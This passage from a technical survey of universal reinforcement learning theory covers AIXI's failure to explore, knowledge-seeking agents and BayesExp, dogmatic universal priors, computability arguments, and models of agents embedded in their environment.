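The example with the hidden reward shows how this happens. Suppose a Bayesian agent considers one environment without a hidden reward and, for every T, another in which three downs in a row reveal the reward from cycle T onwards. Going down three times is worth 0.81 if the reward is there. If it is not, the agent gets three zeros and then ½ forever, which is worth about 0.36. If we ignore later chances to search, exploring is better than a guaranteed ½ only if the probability of the reward is above 30%.

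All these environments look the same while the agent goes up, so their posterior weights do not change. Each failed search rules out the environments in which the reward should have appeared by then. Because the prior weights have a finite sum, the weight of the remaining environments would tend to zero if the searches continued. So from some cycle on, the expected gain from another search is always too small to justify the reward lost by searching. If the true environment introduces the reward only after that cycle, the agent receives ½ forever when 0.81 is available.

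The agent in this example makes no mistake by its own standards. It explores only if it expects the information to bring at least as much reward as it gives up by exploring, and with discounting, that reward has to come soon.

### Knowledge-seeking agents and BayesExp

An agent that values information for its own sake explores much more. Orseau proposed two such knowledge-seeking agents, the second in later work with Lattimore and Hutter. The first, the entropy-seeking agent, prefers results that it cannot predict, so a device that flips coins can occupy it forever. The second, the information-seeking agent, maximises how much it expects its beliefs about the environment to change. If two environments are equally likely and an action reveals which is real, that action is worth 1 bit the first time and nothing afterwards. Once this agent knows that a coin is fair, further flips are worth nothing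 to it.

Leike and Hutter note that the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which AIXI generally does not do. They prove that, for finite lifetimes, both knowledge-seeking agents have optimal policies in Δ3 and ε-optimal policies that are limit computable, the same levels as for AIXI.

Lattimore's doctoral thesis of 2013 combined the information-seeking agent with AIXI in an agent called BayesExp. It uses thresholds εₜ that shrink to zero. In each cycle in which it is free to choose, it proceeds as follows:

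1. It calculates how much information it could expect to gain over the effective horizon Hₜ(εₜ).
2. If the answer is more than εₜ, it follows the optimal information-seeking policy for Hₜ(εₜ) cycles.
3. Otherwise it follows AIXI's policy for one cycle.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition, but γ(t) = 1/t² does not.

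Because BayesExp follows exactly optimal policies, ties between actions make it hard to compute. Leike places it in Δ3, and Leike and Hutter expect that it is not limit computable. However, they prove that near-optimal policies are enough. Their version follows a policy within 2^(−t) of AIXI's value when it seeks reward, and one within εₜ/2 of the best possible information gain when it explores. It is limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if the thresholds form a computable, nonincreasing sequence of positive numbers with

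εₜ → 0 and Hₜ(εₜ) / (t · εₜ) → 0.

The first condition ensures that the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties. The second makes the fraction of cycles spent exploring approach zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the thresholds εₜ = 1/√t satisfy both. In cycle one million, the agent explores for 66 cycles if it expects to gain more than 0.001 bits. The ratio in the second condition is 0.066 at that point and falls to about 0.00013 by cycle 10^12.

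The proof needs a small repair that the paper does not include. If the best possible information gain is exactly εₜ, a program's estimates of it may keep crossing that threshold, so the program never settles on whether to explore. Using two thresholds fixes this. For a given history, the program switches its provisional answer to "explore" only when the estimate rises above εₜ, and switches back only when the estimate falls below εₜ/2. The answer then settles, and the rest of the proof works if the information-seeking policy comes within εₜ/4 of the best possible information gain.

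Weak asymptotic optimality can require reckless behaviour. Suppose BayesExp earns 0.9 per cycle and the only thing it has left to learn is what a certain button does. It assigns 99% probability to the button reducing its reward to zero forever and 1% to the button raising it to 1 forever. Pressing the button gives an expected reward of 0.01 per cycle, compared with 0.9 for leaving it alone. But the result would provide about 0.08 bits of information, and with εₜ = 1/√t the threshold falls below this in cycle 154. The agent then presses the button and is almost certainly trapped, after which it has no loss under the definition.

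### Bad universal priors

Because AIXI fails to explore, its behaviour also depends heavily on the universal machine that defines its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a suitable choice of machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

Let π be any computable policy. The construction uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

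ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

which is still a universal mixture because it contains ξ with a positive weight. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

If ε = 0.01, the weights of ν and ξ in the mixture stay at 100 to 1 while the agent follows π, because both predict the same percepts. Deviating is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most 1/101 in the mixture. Following π is worth the same in the mixture as in ξ, so the agent follows π as long as that value stays above 0.01.

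For example, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and π predicts every third bit correctly and the rest incorrectly. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π averages a reward of ⅓ per cycle, while random guessing would average ½.

The same change of prior barely affects pure prediction. Since ξ′ assigns every history at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ does, the bound on the total squared error of ξ′ is larger by at most ½ ln 200, or about 2.6. The data gradually correct a predictor's bad prior, but an agent that never deviates from π gets no data about what would happen if it did.

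Making ε small enough brings AIXI's value at the start as close as desired to π's in every environment. This undermines a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, defined as a policy's value in ξ at the start. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but only if the measure and the agent use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Leike and Hutter also show that, with a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

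For an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles, the prior can even make all policies equally good. Leike and Hutter build a machine that uses the first m bits of its random program as a key. With two actions, coded as 0 and 1, the machine flips the action in cycle k if the k-th bit of the key is 1. The environment receives random actions whatever the agent does, so the percepts do not depend on the agent's choices.

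Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property. Any rival must at some point choose a different action from the one the policy chooses. Some computable environment leads to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the policy's action is taken and 0 forever if the rival's is.

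One response is to allow only natural universal machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate each other, but proved that the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate a reference machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. The proposal also does not exclude dogmatic priors for simple policies. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs about 7 extra bits to simulate the reference machine, and if the policy π has a short description, the reference machine can simulate the dogmatic machine with a short program.

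Replacing ξ with a computable prior does not by itself solve the problem. Leike and Hutter point out that any Bayesian mixture over environments that respond to actions can become dogmatic if its designer can choose the weights freely. Leike extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture.

The table compares the guarantees for AIXI, for the limit-computable version of BayesExp and for computable agents.

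| Guarantee | AIXI | Limit-computable BayesExp | Computable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the value of its own policy | yes | yes | with S_Kt, on average, in polynomial-time environments and with a bounded horizon |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments | no | yes, under the conditions on εₜ | no |
| Strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments | no | no | no |
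| Pareto optimal | yes | yes | yes, like every policy |

### Which AIXI does a computable agent approximate?

Each universal machine defines a different AIXI, and any computable agent, however bad, performs almost exactly like one of them. Sterkenburg argues similarly that, for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and limits on its resources so that the predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's prior. Calling an agent an approximation of AIXI is therefore informative only once the machine is fixed.

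With a fixed machine, the anytime algorithm for ε-optimal AIXI qualifies as an approximation of AIXI, and so does AIXItl if the necessary proofs exist. MC-AIXI-CTW does not, because it shares AIXI's design but uses a different prior, which no amount of computing time would turn into AIXI's.

For pure prediction, the predictions of M converge to the true probabilities on every machine, but computable approximations based on different machines may disagree forever because they are not universal. Sterkenburg cites the resulting dilemma from Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. A defender of Solomonoff's theory cannot use approximations to answer the objection about uncomputability and also use convergence to answer the objection about the choice of machine. For AIXI, convergence does not answer the second objection even without approximations, because two dogmatic priors can make it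 follow different policies forever.

Because it explores, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever universal machine defines its prior. But this guarantee does not limit how much reward the agent loses before its average loss becomes small, and a bad prior can make that period very long.

### Is limit computability enough?

Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be at least limit computable. They present their version of BayesExp as such an ideal because it is weakly asymptotically optimal, and weak asymptotic optimality was the only nontrivial, objective standard they knew of for general agents.

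One objection is that a limit-computable agent has no error bound at any finite time. If a computable rule decides when to stop its anytime algorithm, the result is a computable agent, and no computable agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. The guarantee is therefore lost, as it is when approximations of M are stopped this way. Writing about predictors, Sterkenburg adds that if no program can decide when to stop, the ideal is not within practical reach.

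Lattimore and Hutter reply to such worries that the environment that defeats a computable agent is roughly as complex as the agent itself and is designed only to oppose it. Most real environments are not like this, although one that contains another learning agent might be, which could lead to an arms race in complexity. They add that people usually care about how an agent behaves soon, not in the limit.

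This is a good defence of computable agents, but it weakens the case for choosing an ideal by its behaviour in the limit. If losing weak asymptotic optimality does little harm in practice, having it is little reason to choose an ideal. Limit computability is more convincing as a test for ruling out definitions. If an agent fails it, no program's successive answers settle on the agent's actions, even with unlimited time.

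### Putnam's argument and the use of an ideal

Putnam showed in 1963, by a diagonal argument, that no computable inductive method eventually detects every computable pattern. Sterkenburg (2019), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, concludes that Solomonoff's theory does not avoid this result.

"Universal" can mean two things here. Sterkenburg calls a predictor universally reliable if it learns every computable source of data. This is useful only if the real source is computable, which is hard to establish. A predictor is universally optimal if it does nearly as well as every possible prediction method, whatever the source. A Bayesian mixture is optimal in this sense relative to the methods it contains. If a method has weight 2^(−20), the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that method's loss by at most 20 bits on any data, even uncomputable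 data.

Optimality therefore requires no assumption about nature, but it requires a definition of a possible prediction method. If only computable methods count, the mixture of all of them does not. Solomonoff and Levin's larger class includes M, but M's predictions do not meet the requirement that defines the class. Sterkenburg also finds it hard to see why this class should be the right definition.

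A defender could reply that M is the best available compromise, since it is close to computable and still learns every computable source. Sterkenburg answers that M fails both of Putnam's conditions in spirit, because it is not computable and its hypothesis class is larger than necessary. If computability is not required, a mixture of all computable measures would be simpler and give proper probabilities. Leike and Hutter's criterion offers some reason to prefer M, because M has an anytime algorithm, whereas the most direct way to calculate the simpler mixture requires knowing which programs define measures, which is a Π2 question.

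Solomonoff described his theory as a "gold standard" for induction. On this view, it resembles philosophical ideals of rationality, which people can try to approach but cannot meet. Sterkenburg doubts that this provides much guidance. Every computable method lacks universal reliability, the one property that made M special, and the theory does not determine which approximations are better in the short term. The only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible. Arguing for a particular approximation then means arguing for particular assumptions about the data, and Sterkenburg recommends studying those assumptions directly.

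This criticism applies to AIXI as a target for engineers. It has less force against using the theory to find out which problems remain when computing power is unlimited. AIXI stops exploring and depends on the choice of universal machine even though it makes no errors of calculation, so faster computers alone cannot solve these problems. The results also help explain the design of practical agents. Veness and colleagues had to add a rule that made MC-AIXI-CTW take random actions because it planned only a few cycles ahead, but Orseau's theorem implies that in some environments the agent would still have needed such a rule if it had planned further ahead.

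### Agents that are part of their environment

Nate Soares and others raise a different objection, that AIXI and AIXItl misdescribe any agent that is part of the world it acts in. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A robot's processor obeys the same physical laws as everything around it. AIXI can consider the hypothesis that its percepts will stop, but not the hypothesis that an event in the environment will change how it chooses actions.

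AIXI's uncomputability makes the problem worse. All of its hypotheses describe environments that a program can approximate from below, so none of them can describe a world that computes AIXI's actions. AIXItl is computable, so some of the environments in ξ contain copies of it, but it still evaluates its candidate programs as if their actions came from outside the environment. It makes the same mistake on a small scale in the earlier bet on factoring a large number, which it accepts without accounting for the time limit that will interrupt its calculation.

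Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct remedy, an agent they call joint AIXI. It uses Solomonoff's prior for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the same program can explain both. After each action, hypotheses that predicted it gain weight, which affects what the agent expects to see next.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment in which each percept is a copy of the latest action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's prior assigns to the correct percepts tends to zero. AIXI's usual mixture ξ keeps this probability above a fixed positive number, because it treats actions as inputs and does not have to predict them. The proof uses Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's sequence, in which every second bit repeats the one before it.

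This proof uses an uncomputable, specially chosen sequence of actions that joint AIXI might never produce, so nobody knows whether the agent would fail in practice. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI is harder to compute than its own hypotheses, so its actions need not fit any of them. If a computable policy acted in a computable environment that is a measure, the actions and percepts together would have a computable distribution, and Solomonoff's convergence bound would apply. In this respect the failure results from the ideal's uncomputability. As in pure prediction, normalising the prior removes the failure for deterministic environments, and the question is open for random ones.

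These difficulties give Hutter's original design some support. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that Hutter had good reason to invent a separate mixture for environments instead of applying Solomonoff's prior to everything.

Other proposals change more of the theory. Self-AIXI, which Catt and others introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. In the most extreme version of Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 framework, the agent is just a group of bits in the environment's memory, which other processes can overwrite. Wyeth and Hutter think this version covers every problem of embedded agents but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. They prefer reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include environments that contain the agent. Its main limitation, in their view, is that it still assumes unlimited computation,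 so it is unclear how such an agent would reason about improving its own program.
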